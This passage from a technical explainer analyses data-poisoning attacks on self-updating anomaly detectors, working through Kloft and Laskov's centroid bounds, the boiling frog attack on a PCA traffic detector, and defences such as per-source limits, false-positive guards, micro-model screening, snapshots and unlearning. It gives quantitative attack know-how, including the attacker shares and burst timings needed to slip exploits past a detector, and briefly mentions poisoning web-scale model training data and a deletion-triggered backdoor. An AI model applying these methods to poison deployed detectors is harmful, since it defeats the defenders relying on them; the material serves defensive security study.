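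Nearest-out may not have this ceiling. Kloft and Laskov leave it out of their analysis of mixed streams on the grounds that it differs from average-out only by a constant factor, but they found that factor for an attacker who supplies all the data. In a mixed stream, a normal point tends to replace another normal point, so it may leave the attacker's points in place. In the example with readings 8, 9, 11 and 12, the attacker's 13 replaces the 12, and a later normal reading of 9 replaces the old 9, so the centroid does not move back.

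### When the detector rejects normal points

The assumption that the detector always admits normal points favours the defender. As the sphere moves towards the target, the normal points on the far side, which would have pulled hardest against the attack, fall outside it first. Kloft and Laskov note that the centroid speeds up once normal points start to drop out, so they add a limit on false positives.

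The assumption matters more as the displacement grows. In the simulated 100-dimensional Gaussian data, the detector initially rejects one normal point in a thousand. By a rough calculation, it rejects about three in a thousand after moving 0.18 radii, which barely weakens the normal points' pull. The pull is strongest at about 0.45 radii. Beyond that, the detector rejects so many normal points that their combined pull declines, even though each admitted point pulls harder.

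For these data, an attacker who supplies more than about 27 percent of the stream can push the centroid past that maximum. The normal points then can't hold the centroid back, and it keeps moving, although the simple formula predicts that it would stop at 0.37 radii for a 27 percent share. The maximum is therefore unreliable for large shares, and the exact share at which it fails depends on how the normal data are distributed.

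In the model, normal behaviour is also fixed. If the normal mean instead drifts s radii towards the target, and the detector still admits the normal points, the centroid settles near s + ν/(1 − ν). For a target that requires a shift of 0.179 radii, a legitimate drift of 0.1 radii towards it would cut the critical share from 15.2 to 7.3 percent.

### The shares that web exploits require

Kloft and Laskov measured how far each of the 20 web exploits lay beyond the boundary, in radii, and used that distance to calculate a critical share for each exploit. They repeated the procedure ten times.

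| Exploit | Distance beyond boundary | Critical share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5 |
| AWStats ConfigDir execution | 0.067 | 6.3 |
| Barracuda image execution | 0.073 | 6.8 |
| PHP include | 0.097 | 8.8 |
| Pajax execute | 0.107 | 9.7 |
| eDirectory host | 0.153 | 13.2 |
| IIS Unicode | 0.153 | 13.3 |
| rproxy | 0.155 | 13.4 |
| HTTP tunnel | 0.160 | 13.8 |
| IIS 5.0 printer | 0.161 | 13.8 |
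| IIS 5.0 IDQ | 0.162 | 14.0 |
| PeerCast URL | 0.163 | 14.0 |
| BadBlue ext overflow | 0.168 | 14.4 |
| IIS w3who | 0.168 | 14.4 |
| PHP XML-RPC | 0.172 | 14.7 |
| IIS 4.0 HTR | 0.176 | 14.9 |
| Apache chunked encoding | 0.176 | 15.0 |
| PHP vBulletin | 0.176 | 15.0 |
| IAWebmail | 0.178 | 15.1 |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2 |

The accompanying text gives the range as 5 to 20 percent, but the highest value in the table is 15.2. Fifteen of the exploits need more than 13 percent, and the other five need less than 10. Limiting an attacker to 13 percent would therefore stop the same fifteen exploits as limiting them to 10 percent. Stopping all twenty would require a limit of about 5 percent.

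Each distance is the median across several recorded versions of the same exploit. An attacker who can choose among versions would pick the nearest one and might need to supply a smaller share of the data than the table suggests.

The radius has a large effect here too. If the operator reduced it by a tenth, the critical share would rise from 5.5 to 14.9 percent for the nearest exploit and from 15.2 to 23.7 percent for the farthest, but there would be more false alarms.

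Kloft and Laskov tested the prediction for the farthest exploit by simulating attacks on an average-out detector. Poisoning points made up 5, 10, 14 or 16 percent of the data it received, and the rest were normal requests. Each attack ran for ten windows' worth of arrivals. The attack succeeded at 16 percent but not at 14 percent, which is consistent with the predicted threshold of 15.2 percent, and Kloft and Laskov call the bounds "surprisingly tight". The detector could reject normal requests in this simulation, so the result also supports the simplified formula at small displacements.

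They repeated the test with the nearest exploit, whose predicted threshold is 5.5 percent. In the plot, the attack with a 6 percent share succeeded and the one with 4.5 percent failed. The text gives the failed share as "0.45", but this should be 0.045. An attacker with 45 percent of the stream would have a ceiling of about 0.82 radii and would pass this target easily.

The two tests place the threshold within a range of one and a half to two percentage points for each exploit. However, they use one set of normal traffic without long-term drift and keep the attacker's share constant.

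### Lucky runs and deliberate bursts

The ceiling limits the average displacement, but individual attacks can produce more or less than the average. Kloft and Laskov prove that this variation disappears as the window and the number of arrivals both grow. With a fixed window, some variation remains because attack points sometimes arrive close together by chance.

A new calculation with the same update rule gives the size of this variation. For n = 1,000 and an attacker share of 14 percent, the standard deviation is at least about 0.01 radii once the centroid has settled around its ceiling of 0.163. The displacement would then exceed 0.18 about 4 percent of the time, so a patient attacker just below the critical share would eventually succeed. With n = 100,000, the standard deviation is a tenth as large, and displacements above 0.18 become extremely rare. Under keep-all, the variation shrinks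 as data accumulate, provided the attacker supplies less than half of the data.

An attacker can send poisoning requests in a burst rather than rely on chance. On the institute's servers, 200 poisoning requests sent within a minute would arrive alongside only about ten normal ones, though they would make up just 1.4 percent of the day's traffic. Against an average-out window of 1,000, this burst would move the centroid almost 0.2 radii, enough for any of the 20 exploits. Normal traffic would take about ten minutes to pull the sphere back past the farthest exploit.

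The risk therefore depends on the attacker's largest share over a stretch of arrivals shorter than the window, and an operator who calculates a daily average can badly underestimate it. A large window helps, because the same 200 requests would move a detector holding 145,000 points by only 0.0014 radii. The operator can also collect a full day of data and shuffle it before updating the detector, so that the risk depends on the daily share instead.

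### Estimating the attacker's share

An operator can't measure ν by counting attack points, because the detector admits them for looking normal. Kloft and Laskov write only that realistic values depend on the application. A related problem is estimating how many points an unknown attacker would need. Bhargava, in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, aims to estimate the expected minimum number of poisoning samples for a given detector, and calls this estimate a necessary step in risk analysis. The operator then has to compare that number with what an attacker could plausibly supply.

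For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who could reach their training data and models, and compared the answers with the assumptions in academic research. They concluded that researchers who study poisoning assume attackers can alter impractically large fractions of the training data. They give the example of a company where an attacker can reach only 1 percent of it. With a constant share of 1 percent, an attacker could move a centroid detector about 0.01 radii, far too little for any of the 20 exploits.

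The survey by Grosse and colleagues asked about access but did not measure traffic, and they warn that real systems may be more exposed than their questions about public access show. A detector that learns from requests to a public website is among the more exposed, since anyone can send it data.

Limiting attackers to a small share of the data also doesn't protect every kind of model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), a study of the large collections of web data used to train AI models, reports that corrupting 0.01 percent of the examples can be enough to poison a model. This figure doesn't contradict the critical shares above, which apply only to the centroid detector, because the study covers different models and attacks.

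The operator of a public service can start with traffic volume. If the attacker's requests come on top of normal traffic, a displacement of D requires the total volume to rise by a fraction D. On the institute's servers, with about 14,500 normal requests a day, the nearest exploit would require about 840 extra requests a day and the farthest about 2,600. One computer could send the larger number by making a request every 33 seconds, so a small site's own traffic gives it little protection. Kloft and Laskov argue that the necessary bandwidth could become exorbitantly expensive on highly visible sites. On a site with 100 million normal requests a day, the farthest exploit would require almost 18 million extra requests a day, or more than 200 a second.

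### Limits on each source

Operators can make it harder for an attacker to supply a large share of the training data by limiting how many points each source contributes. A source might be a user account, a device or a network address. The system can still serve every request and leave the excess out of the training data.

If no source may supply more than 0.1 percent of the training points, an attacker needs at least 55 sources to reach the critical share for the nearest exploit and 152 for the farthest. Without such a limit, one source could be enough. The operator should apply the limit over short periods as well as whole days, because sending a full day's allowance in one minute produces the burst described above.

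This defence works only if sources are hard to acquire. *Mithridates* (2023), a study of how training pipelines resist poisoning, says that the resources an attacker needs are roughly proportional to the amount of data compromised. One account may be easy to take over unnoticed, but an attacker who needs many has to create and maintain them while avoiding moderation. *Mithridates* also warns that social media platforms and crowd-sourced datasets can be targets of sybil attacks, in which one person runs many false identities. If new accounts are free, a limit per account achieves little, and the detector's operator needs to limit something scarcer, such as verified customers or physical devices.

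A limit can even help the attacker if it removes too much normal data. Suppose 10,000 of the institute's 14,500 daily requests came from a few busy sources, and a limit of ten requests per source cut those 10,000 to 500. Only 5,000 normal requests would remain in the training data. For the farthest exploit, the attacker would then need about 900 requests a day from about 90 sources, instead of the 2,600 requests from 260 sources needed against the full normal traffic. Before setting a limit, an operator should check how much normal data it would exclude and recalculate the critical number of attack points from what remains.

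## Pausing updates and removing bad data afterwards

Besides limiting each source before its data reach the detector, an operator can watch the detector and stop it learning when its behaviour changes. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false positive rate, because a sphere that moves towards an attacker's target also moves away from some of the normal data.

### The false-positive guard

In the example with readings 8, 9, 11 and 12, three attack points were enough to make the detector flag the 8. The same happens with larger datasets, so the false positive rate rises as an attack proceeds.

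The guard is an upper limit, α, on that rate. In Kloft and Laskov's model, a detector that exceeds the limit abandons its current centroid and loads a safe state, the centroid from before the attack, so the attacker has to start again. For practical use they also mention simply switching off updates. With an attacker's share of ν, the expected displacement of a guarded detector is at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

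If the attacker supplies 5 percent of the data and α is 0.005, this comes to 0.0579 radii. Without the guard, the ceiling is ν/(1 − ν), or 0.0526.

It may seem odd that the guarded detector has the higher bound. The lower figure depends on the assumption that the detector admits every normal point, however far the sphere has moved. The guard replaces that assumption with a rule that an operator can enforce, and the cost is small: the critical share falls from 15.2 to 14.8 percent for the farthest of the 20 web exploits and from 5.5 to 5.0 percent for the nearest. (The reset condition as printed in the paper has its inequality reversed, so that the detector would reset while false alarms were rare.)

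The bound is loose when the attacker supplies a large share of the data. At 50 percent it allows a displacement of one full radius, but the guard would normally trip long before that, at a point that depends on how the normal data are distributed. For the simulated 100-dimensional Gaussian data, a rough new calculation gives a false positive rate of 0.005, enough to trip the guard, at a displacement of about 0.21 radii. The guard would therefore stop an attack that needed a larger displacement, whatever the attacker's share. But the farthest of the 20 web exploits needs only 0.179 radii, so with data like these an attacker who supplied enough of the stream could reach any of them before the guard tripped.

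A loosely fitted sphere delays the guard further. If every normal point lies within 0.8 radii of the original centroid, none can fall outside the sphere until the centroid has moved more than 0.2 radii.

### Choosing the limit

The limit must be high enough for the detector to keep learning but low enough to catch an attack before it finishes. Kloft and Laskov used their recorded web requests to look for such a limit. They trained a detector on 1,000 normal requests, with a radius chosen for a false positive rate of 0.001. They then fed it normal requests mixed with poisoning points aimed at the farthest exploit, and after each step they measured the false positive rate on 500 normal requests held out from training. For each share of poisoning points in the mix, they recorded the highest rate over 10,000 steps and ten runs. They concluded that a limit of α = 0.005 was reasonable and would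 not disrupt normal operation.

The experiment is better evidence that the guard would not interfere with normal operation than that it would stop an attack. Kloft and Laskov assumed this limit in their simulated attacks on the farthest exploit, and a 16 percent share was still enough to succeed, as the bound allows.

The measurement was also coarse. With 500 requests, three false alarms are enough to push the measured rate above 0.005. A detector with a true rate of 0.001 would produce three or more by chance in about 1.4 percent of such samples.

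### Holding new data back

Kloft and Laskov propose storing incoming data, for example for 24 hours, and training on them only when there are enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably. At the institute's volume of 14,500 requests a day, a rate of 0.001 produces about 15 false alarms and a rate of 0.005 about 73, so the two are easy to tell apart. The operator could lower the limit to 0.002, or 29 false alarms. If requests were independent, chance alone would push the count above 29 only about once in 4,000 days. In the Gaussian data, the lower limit would trigger after about 0.13 radii, early enough to protect against targets as far away as 15 of the 20 exploits.

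The test should cover the retrained detector before it is deployed. Testing only the current detector is not enough, because a single batch from an attacker in full control can move the centroid by up to a radius.

Delay also gives the operator time to learn about an attack from other sources, such as a customer's complaint or a newly published signature, while the bad data are still in storage. But the detector adapts more slowly. Just before each daily update, the newest training point is 14,500 requests old. An average-out detector with n = 1,000 would then lag a steady drift by about 15,500 requests, compared with 1,000 if it updated immediately. An operator who can accept that delay may as well use a much larger window, which also makes the detector harder to move.

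### Deciding which alarms are false

Kloft and Laskov measured false positives on requests they knew to be normal. An operator of a live system has no such labels but can get them in two ways.

One safeguard is to keep a trusted sample of normal data and test the detector on it. This works until normal behaviour changes. A detector that correctly adapts to the change then starts to flag the old sample as anomalous, which sets off a false alarm. The operator then has to inspect and replace the sample.

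The other is to check live alarms. Counting them all as false would let an attacker trip the guard deliberately. At the institute, 58 junk requests a day on top of the usual 15 false alarms would push the false alarm rate past 0.5 percent. The detector would then stop learning and raise more and more false alarms as normal behaviour drifted.

*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) proposes checking alarms automatically with a shadow sensor, a copy of the protected server instrumented to detect whether a request actually triggers an attack. One such set of instruments makes a server about 44 times slower, so the shadow sensor processes only flagged requests. If the detector flags 0.1 percent of normal requests, the average response time rises by 4.3 percent. By the same formula, it would rise by about 22 percent at the guard's limit of 0.5 percent. Both figures are estimates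 based on published overheads. A shadow sensor recognizes only certain classes of attack, and Cretu and colleagues do not treat it as infallible.

Even perfectly verified false alarms can come from either poisoning or genuine drift. Under drift, the detector's centroid lags behind the normal data, and normal points fall outside the sphere just as they do during an attack. In the Gaussian data, a lag of 0.21 radii would trip a guard set at 0.005. Without a guard, an average-out detector can follow drift of a little under 0.4r/n per point, and the guard roughly halves this to 0.21r/n. After poisoning, the operator should stop updating the detector and return it to an earlier state, but after drift, stopping lets the false alarms grow and going back makes them worse.

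Recent work has not removed this difficulty. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls it "drift-anomaly ambiguity" and describes it as inherent whenever drift and anomalies occur together. The paper notes that researchers have mostly studied the two separately, and that anomaly detection methods often assume that normal data do not change, while drift detection methods assume that anomalies are rare.

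A separate drift detector can also become a target. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, consider a company that retrains its malware classifier on the files that have drifted furthest from its training data. One of the two drift detectors they attack measures a file's distance from the centroid of its class in a space learned by a neural network. Analysts can examine only a limited number of files, 500 in most experiments, so the attacker wants malware that the classifier classifies as harmless and the drift detector ranks below the top 500. The poison consists of harmless programs with an added pattern, so an analyst is right to label them harmless and the label check finds nothing wrong.

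Yang and colleagues found that some attacks that work on the classifier work poorly on the drift detector, so the detector is an extra obstacle for attackers. Their poisoning experiments assume that the attacker supplied every file added in retraining, which favours the attacker.

### Screening with several small models

An operator can also screen individual points before training on them. Cretu and colleagues developed a way to do this when the data may already contain attacks. They divide the data into slices of a few hours and train a small model, called a micro-model, on each slice. Every micro-model then classifies every network packet as normal or abnormal. If the share of micro-models that classify a packet as abnormal exceeds a threshold V, they leave the packet out of the final training set. Micro-models trained on more packets have more weight in this share.

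The method relies on attacks being brief. A short attack contaminates the models for one or two slices, so the other models outvote them. With V at 0.35, an attack stays in the data only if models with at least 65 percent of the weight accept it.

Cretu and colleagues tested screening on 500 hours of traffic to three servers, divided into three-hour slices. When trained on the unscreened data, a detector called Anagram learned the attacks as normal and found none of them in the test data. After screening, it found all of them on all three servers, with false positive rates between 0.10 and 0.34 percent. The detection rates of a second detector, Payl, rose from 0, 40 and 64 percent on the three servers to 77, 61 and 87 percent. The attacks in the recorded traffic were all of one kind, aimed at a particular type of web forum.

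They then broke their own assumption by putting one attack packet into every slice, and Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 percent to between 29 and 38 percent. To fix this, they had sites exchange models of the data they had rejected, so that a site whose slices were all contaminated could learn of the attack from others. In tests with one poisoned site and two that had caught the attack, this restored the detection rate to 100 percent. A quick version of the exchange took less than half a minute but raised the false positive rate to roughly double or slightly more. A slower version, which went back to the original packets, took 11 to 33 minutes and did not raise the false positive rate. The exchange can only help if the attacker has not poisoned every site.

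In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues (2009) made the method continuous. They kept 25 micro-models, covering about 75 hours, and dropped the oldest whenever a new one was ready. On traffic recorded at the same site months later, a detector without updates flagged about 7 percent. The updated detector also raised more alarms at first, but its rate then fell below 1 percent.

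Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a legitimate change from an attack slow enough to contaminate most of the micro-models. With V at 0.35 and equal weights, either must appear in 17 of the 25 slices, or about 51 hours of traffic, before the vote accepts it. They suggest using alerts from other sites or the protected server's error messages as outside evidence.

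Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows the individual micro-models can craft points that all of them accept. The next micro-model learns from those points, and the attack proceeds much as it would against a single detector.

A new calculation using the sphere shows how much the screening slows such an attacker. Suppose the micro-models are centroid detectors with the same radius, together trained on n points, and that a new point must satisfy every one of them. The attacker can then place points at most one radius beyond the rearmost model. That model does not move until all the clean slices have expired, which takes n points, so the attacker's long-run speed is one radius per n points, about half the speed under a plain oldest-out window. But with n = 1,000, about 180 attack points would still move a final detector trained on all the slices by 0.18 radii, compared with 166 under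 oldest-out. The screening also halves the fastest drift that the detector can follow.

Another kind of screening tests how each new point affects the detector. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) describe a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which they used on a spam filter. The defender trains the filter with and without a new message and compares the two versions on a quiz set of messages with known labels. If the new message causes substantially more errors, the defender discards it. The defence rejected every message in an attack that used emails containing whole dictionaries.

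One poisoning point has far less effect on a centroid detector. With n = 1,000, it moves the centroid by a thousandth of a radius, and a quiz set would almost never detect the change. An operator could apply the same test to a whole day's stored data, include known exploits in the quiz set, and reject the batch if the retrained detector accepted an exploit that the current one flags. This would not help with unknown exploits, which are the main reason for using an anomaly detector.

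### How long poison lasts

Once a successful attack stops and only clean data arrive, how fast the detector recovers depends on the replacement policy. The table gives calculated figures for a detector that held 1,000 clean points before an attacker in full control moved it 0.18 radii. They apply if normal behaviour has not drifted and the detector admits all the clean data.

| Policy | Attack points used | Clean points to halve the displacement | Clean points to remove 95 percent |
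|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-all | 197 | 1,200 | 22,700 |
| Average-out | 180 | 690 | 3,000 |
| Oldest-out | 166 | 920 | 990 |

Keep-all can only dilute the attack points, because it never removes them. The training set holds 1,197 points when the attack ends, so it has to double to halve the displacement and grow twentyfold to remove 95 percent of it. The twentyfold growth takes about 38 hours at the institute's rate of about 600 requests an hour. The delay increases with the detector's age. If a keep-all detector had collected ten days of traffic before the attack, the attacker would need about 28,600 points to move it the same distance, but removing 95 percent of the displacement would take more than seven months.

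Average-out recovers steadily, because each clean point removes a thousandth of the remaining displacement. Random-out does the same on average.

Under oldest-out, the first 834 clean points replace other clean points, so the centroid stays on average where the attacker left it. The attack points then leave one by one, and the last is gone after 1,000 clean points. Oldest-out therefore has the fastest complete recovery, but the detector may keep accepting the exploit for almost an hour and a half before recovery begins. Under the other two policies, an attacker who stops as soon as the target is inside the boundary loses access almost at once.

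An attacker can extend that access by pushing further than necessary. After a displacement of 0.36 radii, the detector keeps accepting the target for about 1,430 clean points under keep-all, 690 under average-out and 860 under oldest-out.

Nearest-out may never recover fully, because new normal points tend to replace older normal points rather than the attacker's. Detectors that retrain on stored examples have a related problem. *METANOIA* (2025), which describes a continuously learning intrusion detection system, warns that replaying malicious data the system mistook for normal might degrade its performance.

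### When clean data cannot get back in

The admission rule can prevent the detector from recovering. In the Gaussian example, the detector accepts nearly all normal points at a displacement of 0.18 radii, but at a full radius it would accept only about three in 100,000, or one every two or three days at the institute's rate. The attacker's points would then stay in the training set because hardly any clean points could dilute or replace them.

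This failure is easy to notice because the detector would flag nearly all normal traffic. Waiting will not fix it, so the operator has to load an earlier state or add clean data by hand, bypassing the admission rule.

Pausing updates alone has a similar drawback. The detector keeps whatever displacement it had when it stopped learning, so an exploit already inside the boundary stays there for as long as the pause lasts. The operator also has to return the detector to a safe state, as in Kloft and Laskov's model.

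### Snapshots

A snapshot is a stored copy of the detector's state. Snapshots are tiny for keep-all and average-out, but for the other policies they include every stored point.

The snapshots must go back to before the attack began, which may be further back than an operator expects. At the institute, an attacker with a 16 percent share would take about five hours to move an average-out detector with n = 1,000 by 0.18 radii, and about two days to move a keep-all detector that started with 1,000 points the same distance. If the operator kept only the past hour's snapshots, all of them would be poisoned.

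Testing old snapshots against the exploit is a poor way to choose which one to restore. The most recent snapshot that still flags the exploit may be only a few malicious training points away from accepting it, and an attacker who noticed the rollback could quickly add them. If records show when the attacker's first point arrived, the operator should restore a snapshot from before then.

Restoring an earlier snapshot also discards everything legitimate the detector has learned since then. An operator who has saved the incoming data can recover this learning by replaying the data received after the snapshot, without the attacker's points. The saved data should include points the detector rejected, because the poisoned boundary may have rejected some that the clean one would have admitted.

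### Deleting known bad points

If the operator knows which points were bad, deletion can be exact and cheap for a centroid detector. Suppose a keep-all detector holds m points with centroid c, and k of them, with mean b, are bad. Without them the centroid is

(mc − kb) / (m − k).

In the small example, the seven readings after the attack add up to 80.7, and the attacker's three account for 40.7 of that. Removing those three returns the centroid to its original value of 40/4 = 10.

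Under average-out, the operator can also delete bad points exactly, even though the method stores no points, if the operator has logged each movement of the centroid. A bad point moved the centroid by (x − c)/n, and each clean point admitted since then has multiplied what remains of that movement by 1 − 1/n. The operator can subtract the remainder. Under oldest-out, the operator can delete the bad points from the window, but the clean points they displaced are gone unless someone has archived them. After the attack in the table, 834 clean points would remain in the window, and none would remain if the attacker had filled all of it.

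Deleting bad data corrects the average but does not change the detector's past decisions about which readings to admit. Suppose a normal reading of 8 arrived just after the attack in the small example. The detector would have flagged it, because the attack had moved the lower edge of the accepted range to 8.53. Deleting the attacker's readings returns the centroid to 10, but without the attack the detector would have admitted the 8 and the centroid would have moved to 9.6. Getting 9.6 requires replaying the full log without the attacker's readings.

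Both methods depend on records of where each point came from and when it arrived. Poisoning points look normal, so the operator can rarely identify them by their values. If the operator later discovers that someone had taken over an account or device, they can use these records to remove everything that source contributed. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) describes this as a use for machine unlearning, which removes particular training data from a finished model. For example, an intrusion detection system might have to discard what it learned from a compromised sensor.

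Unlearning is harder for more complicated models. Exact methods aim to eliminate the influence of the deleted data completely, while approximate methods only reduce it and could leave part of the displacement an attacker caused. *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026) notes that retraining from scratch after every deletion can take a lot of computation. It also finds a significant gap in research on unlearning for traditional models that learn from tabular data, the usual format for network traffic.

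Attackers can also exploit deletion requests. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) presents an attack that plants a hidden weakness in a model, then activates it by requesting the deletion of legitimate data. Filtering out suspicious requests does little against this, because the data are genuine. The centroid detector has a simple version of the same problem. Deleting a normal point that lies one radius behind the centroid moves the centroid forward by 1/(m − 1) radii, slightly more than adding an attack point at the front does. An operator who accepts deletion requests should therefore limit them for each source, just as for new data.

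## Batch retraining in network, industrial and biometric detectors

Most of the theory so far concerns a detector that has a spherical boundary of fixed radius and retrains after every admitted point. A detector in use may retrain only once a week, recalculate its alarm threshold each time, and have a boundary that is far from spherical. Researchers have attacked several such detectors, and the results only partly match the theory.

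### Replacing the whole training set at once

On one simple schedule, each retraining uses only the data the detector admitted since the previous one. This discards all older data at once, whereas the fixed windows discussed earlier replace points one by one. The calculations in this part are new and apply the centroid detector's rules to this schedule.

As before, an attacker who supplies all the data should place the whole batch where the line from the centroid to the target crosses the boundary, one radius from the centroid. These points then make up the entire training set, so the new centroid lies where the attacker put them. After k retrainings, the centroid has moved k radii. One point per period moves it as far as a million would. By contrast, against a keep-all detector with 1,000 clean points, moving the centroid three radii in five retrainings took 96,656 attack points.

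Now suppose that the attacker supplies a share ν of each batch, and that the detector admits all the normal points, which average out at the original centroid. If the displacement before a retraining is D, the attacker's points lie at D + 1 and the new displacement is ν(D + 1). Starting from zero, this gives ν, then ν + ν², then ν + ν² + ν³. After k retrainings the displacement is

D = ν/(1 − ν) · (1 − ν^k).

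The centroid's displacement has the same ceiling, ν/(1 − ν), as under keep-all and the average-out window, but it approaches that ceiling very quickly because each retraining multiplies the remaining gap by ν. An attacker with 16 percent of the data (ν = 0.16) moves the centroid 0.16 radii at the first retraining and a total of 0.186 radii by the second. Reaching the farthest of Kloft and Laskov's web exploits takes a displacement of 0.179 radii. This requires 17.9 percent of the data in one retraining, or slightly more than 15.2 percent over several, so spreading the attack out reduces the required share very little.

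Clean data from earlier periods no longer count, so the operator depends on the volume of normal data in each period. The web institute receives 14,500 normal requests on an average day, so an attacker would need about 3,160 requests to reach the farthest exploit at a single daily retraining. If normal traffic fell to a tenth of its average on a public holiday, about 320 would be enough. An operator can reduce this risk by combining quiet days with busier ones before retraining.

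Batch replacement recovers well from an attack. Once the attacker stops, the next clean batch returns the centroid to the normal mean, if the detector still admits normal data. It handles drift less well. By the end of a period, the newest point is about one and a half periods newer than the average training point, so the detector admits all normal data only if they move by no more than two thirds of a radius per period. An attacker in full control moves the centroid a full radius per period.

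### A detector for traffic surges

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that retrains on this schedule. It looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic, on Abilene, a backbone network that connected 12 sites across the United States. Traffic can enter at any site and leave at any site, which makes 144 flows. The operator cannot easily measure each flow but can measure the total volume on each of 54 links. This count treats the two directions of a link as separate links and includes each site's connections to its own customers. Because a link carries many flows, a surge in one of them can go unnoticed in the total.

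The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Each five-minute interval produces a list of 54 volumes, or one point in 54 dimensions. Much of the variation is common to many links, and on Abilene four directions account for most of it. The detector treats movement in those four directions as normal. It removes that part of each new point and raises an alarm if the rest, called the residual, is too large:

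‖P(x − c)‖² > Q,

where c is the mean of the training data, P removes the four normal directions, and Q is the threshold.

The normal region surrounds a four-dimensional plane and extends without limit along it. The detector accepts a surge of any size in a normal direction, so an attacker tries to tilt the plane towards the flow that will carry the flood. This is possible because PCA chooses the directions with the most variance, and an attacker can increase the variance in a direction by adding irregular traffic. Suppose a detector with one normal direction learns from data with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. If an attacker adds irregular traffic with a variance of more than 99 in the second direction, PCA chooses that direction as the normal one, and the detector then ignores surges of any size along it.

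Rubinstein and colleagues model an attacker who adds traffic, which they call chaff, to one flow but cannot delay or remove anyone else's traffic. The simplest attacker adds a fixed amount at random times. A better-informed one watches the traffic at the point of entry and adds chaff only when the volume is above average, which exaggerates existing peaks. A third attacker knows the traffic on every link in advance and can add chaff anywhere. This attacker is unrealistic but indicates the worst case.

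The researchers poisoned one week of Abilene traffic from August 2004, trained the detector on it, and then simulated a surge in each of the 144 flows in each of the next week's 2,016 intervals. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 percent of the surges. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10 percent, the detector missed 28 percent if the attacker watched only the point of entry and 38 percent if the attacker knew everything. They chose weeks in which the clean detector worked best.

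### The boiling frog attack

An attacker with more time can start with a little chaff and add more each week. Rubinstein and colleagues named this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale of a frog that stays in a pot of water as it slowly heats. Each week, the system discards the intervals that the current detector flagged and trains a new detector on only the rest of that week's data, so it combines an admission rule with batch replacement.

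They used simulated traffic for this test because the real traffic changed so much that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. For each flow, they fitted regular cycles lasting between 90 minutes and a week, then added noise and occasional harmless surges. The simulated traffic had no long-term drift, which should have made the detector's task easier.

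The attacker increased the poisoning each week by a factor of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 or 1.15. With a factor of 1.15, the detector missed more than 70 percent of surges after three weeks, and with 1.05 it missed 50 percent. With 1.02, the miss rate passed 50 percent within ten weeks. A factor of 1.01 took many weeks to have a similar effect.

The admission rule did little to stop the attack. Under the three slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5 percent of the chaff each week. Under the fastest schedule, it rejected much more at first, but after a month it had trained on enough chaff that its rejection rate fell to about the same level.

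Rubinstein and colleagues define these factors by the weekly growth in average traffic on the attacked links. Growth of 5 percent a week compounds to almost 16 percent over three weeks, and growth of 2 percent a week compounds to 22 percent over ten. In the single-week test, an attacker had to raise traffic by about 18 percent to make the detector miss half the surges. The comparison is rough because one test used real traffic and the other simulated traffic, but a detector that trains only on the latest week should give similar totals, since older chaff leaves the training set with the rest of its week. The gradual increase probably helps the attacker mainly by getting the chaff past the detector and making the growth harder for people to notice.

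The centroid calculation also suggests why the attacker has to keep increasing the amount of poisoned data. An attacker who controls a constant share of the data nearly reaches the ceiling after two or three retrainings and gains almost nothing by waiting longer. The experiment does not measure how much slower the attack would be if the clean weeks stayed in the training set.

### Robust statistics

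ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues propose, keeps the weekly schedule but changes how the detector learns from each batch. Ordinary PCA finds directions with high variance, which a few extreme points can greatly increase. ANTIDOTE instead measures spread by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median. The readings 8, 9, 11 and 12 have a median of 10 and lie 2, 1, 1 and 2 away from it, so their median absolute deviation is 1.5. Replacing the 12 with 1,000 leaves that figure at 1.5 but increases the standard deviation from about 1.8 to about 495. An attacker has to control half the data to push the median absolute deviation arbitrarily far.

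ANTIDOTE also replaces the mean with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all training points. It sets its threshold from the median and the median absolute deviation of the squared residuals. This threshold allows for more large residuals than the usual one.

Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as ordinary PCA. Against the attacker who watched one point of entry, it missed about half as many surges as PCA at each level of chaff. Under the boiling frog attack, it missed fewer than 20 percent of surges after ten weeks at growth factors of 1.01 and 1.02. At 1.05 and 1.15, its miss rate peaked within a few weeks and then fell, because it classified more of the chaff as abnormal as the amounts grew.

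These attacks were designed to defeat ordinary PCA, so they may not be the best ones against ANTIDOTE. The all-knowing attack was the most effective against PCA and the least effective against ANTIDOTE, while random chaff remained a problem for ANTIDOTE. Random chaff adds the same amount of traffic in about half the intervals, which splits the data into two large groups and leaves a robust method with no clear majority to fit. The researchers did not determine the best attack on ANTIDOTE.

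A centroid detector could also use the spatial median, but a new, rough calculation suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Under batch replacement, an attacker who controls 16 percent of the data could move an ordinary mean by up to 0.19 radii. For a single Gaussian measurement with a false positive rate of 0.001, the median would move only about 0.07 radii, and repeated retraining would not increase that shift. In 100 dimensions, the spatial median would move about 0.16 radii, because normal points scatter mostly at right angles to the attack direction and so counteract the shift only weakly.

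### Thresholds that move

The bounds for the centroid detector depend on a fixed radius. The backbone detector recalculates its threshold every time it retrains, and a new calculation for a simpler detector shows how much this can help an attacker. Suppose that the detector watches one measurement, replaces the whole batch each time, and sets its limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. The attacker supplies a share ν of each batch and places every point at the upper limit. Each retraining then raises both the mean and the standard deviation. If normal readings have a standard deviation of 1, the upper limit eventually settles at

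3 / √(1 − 10ν)

above the original mean.

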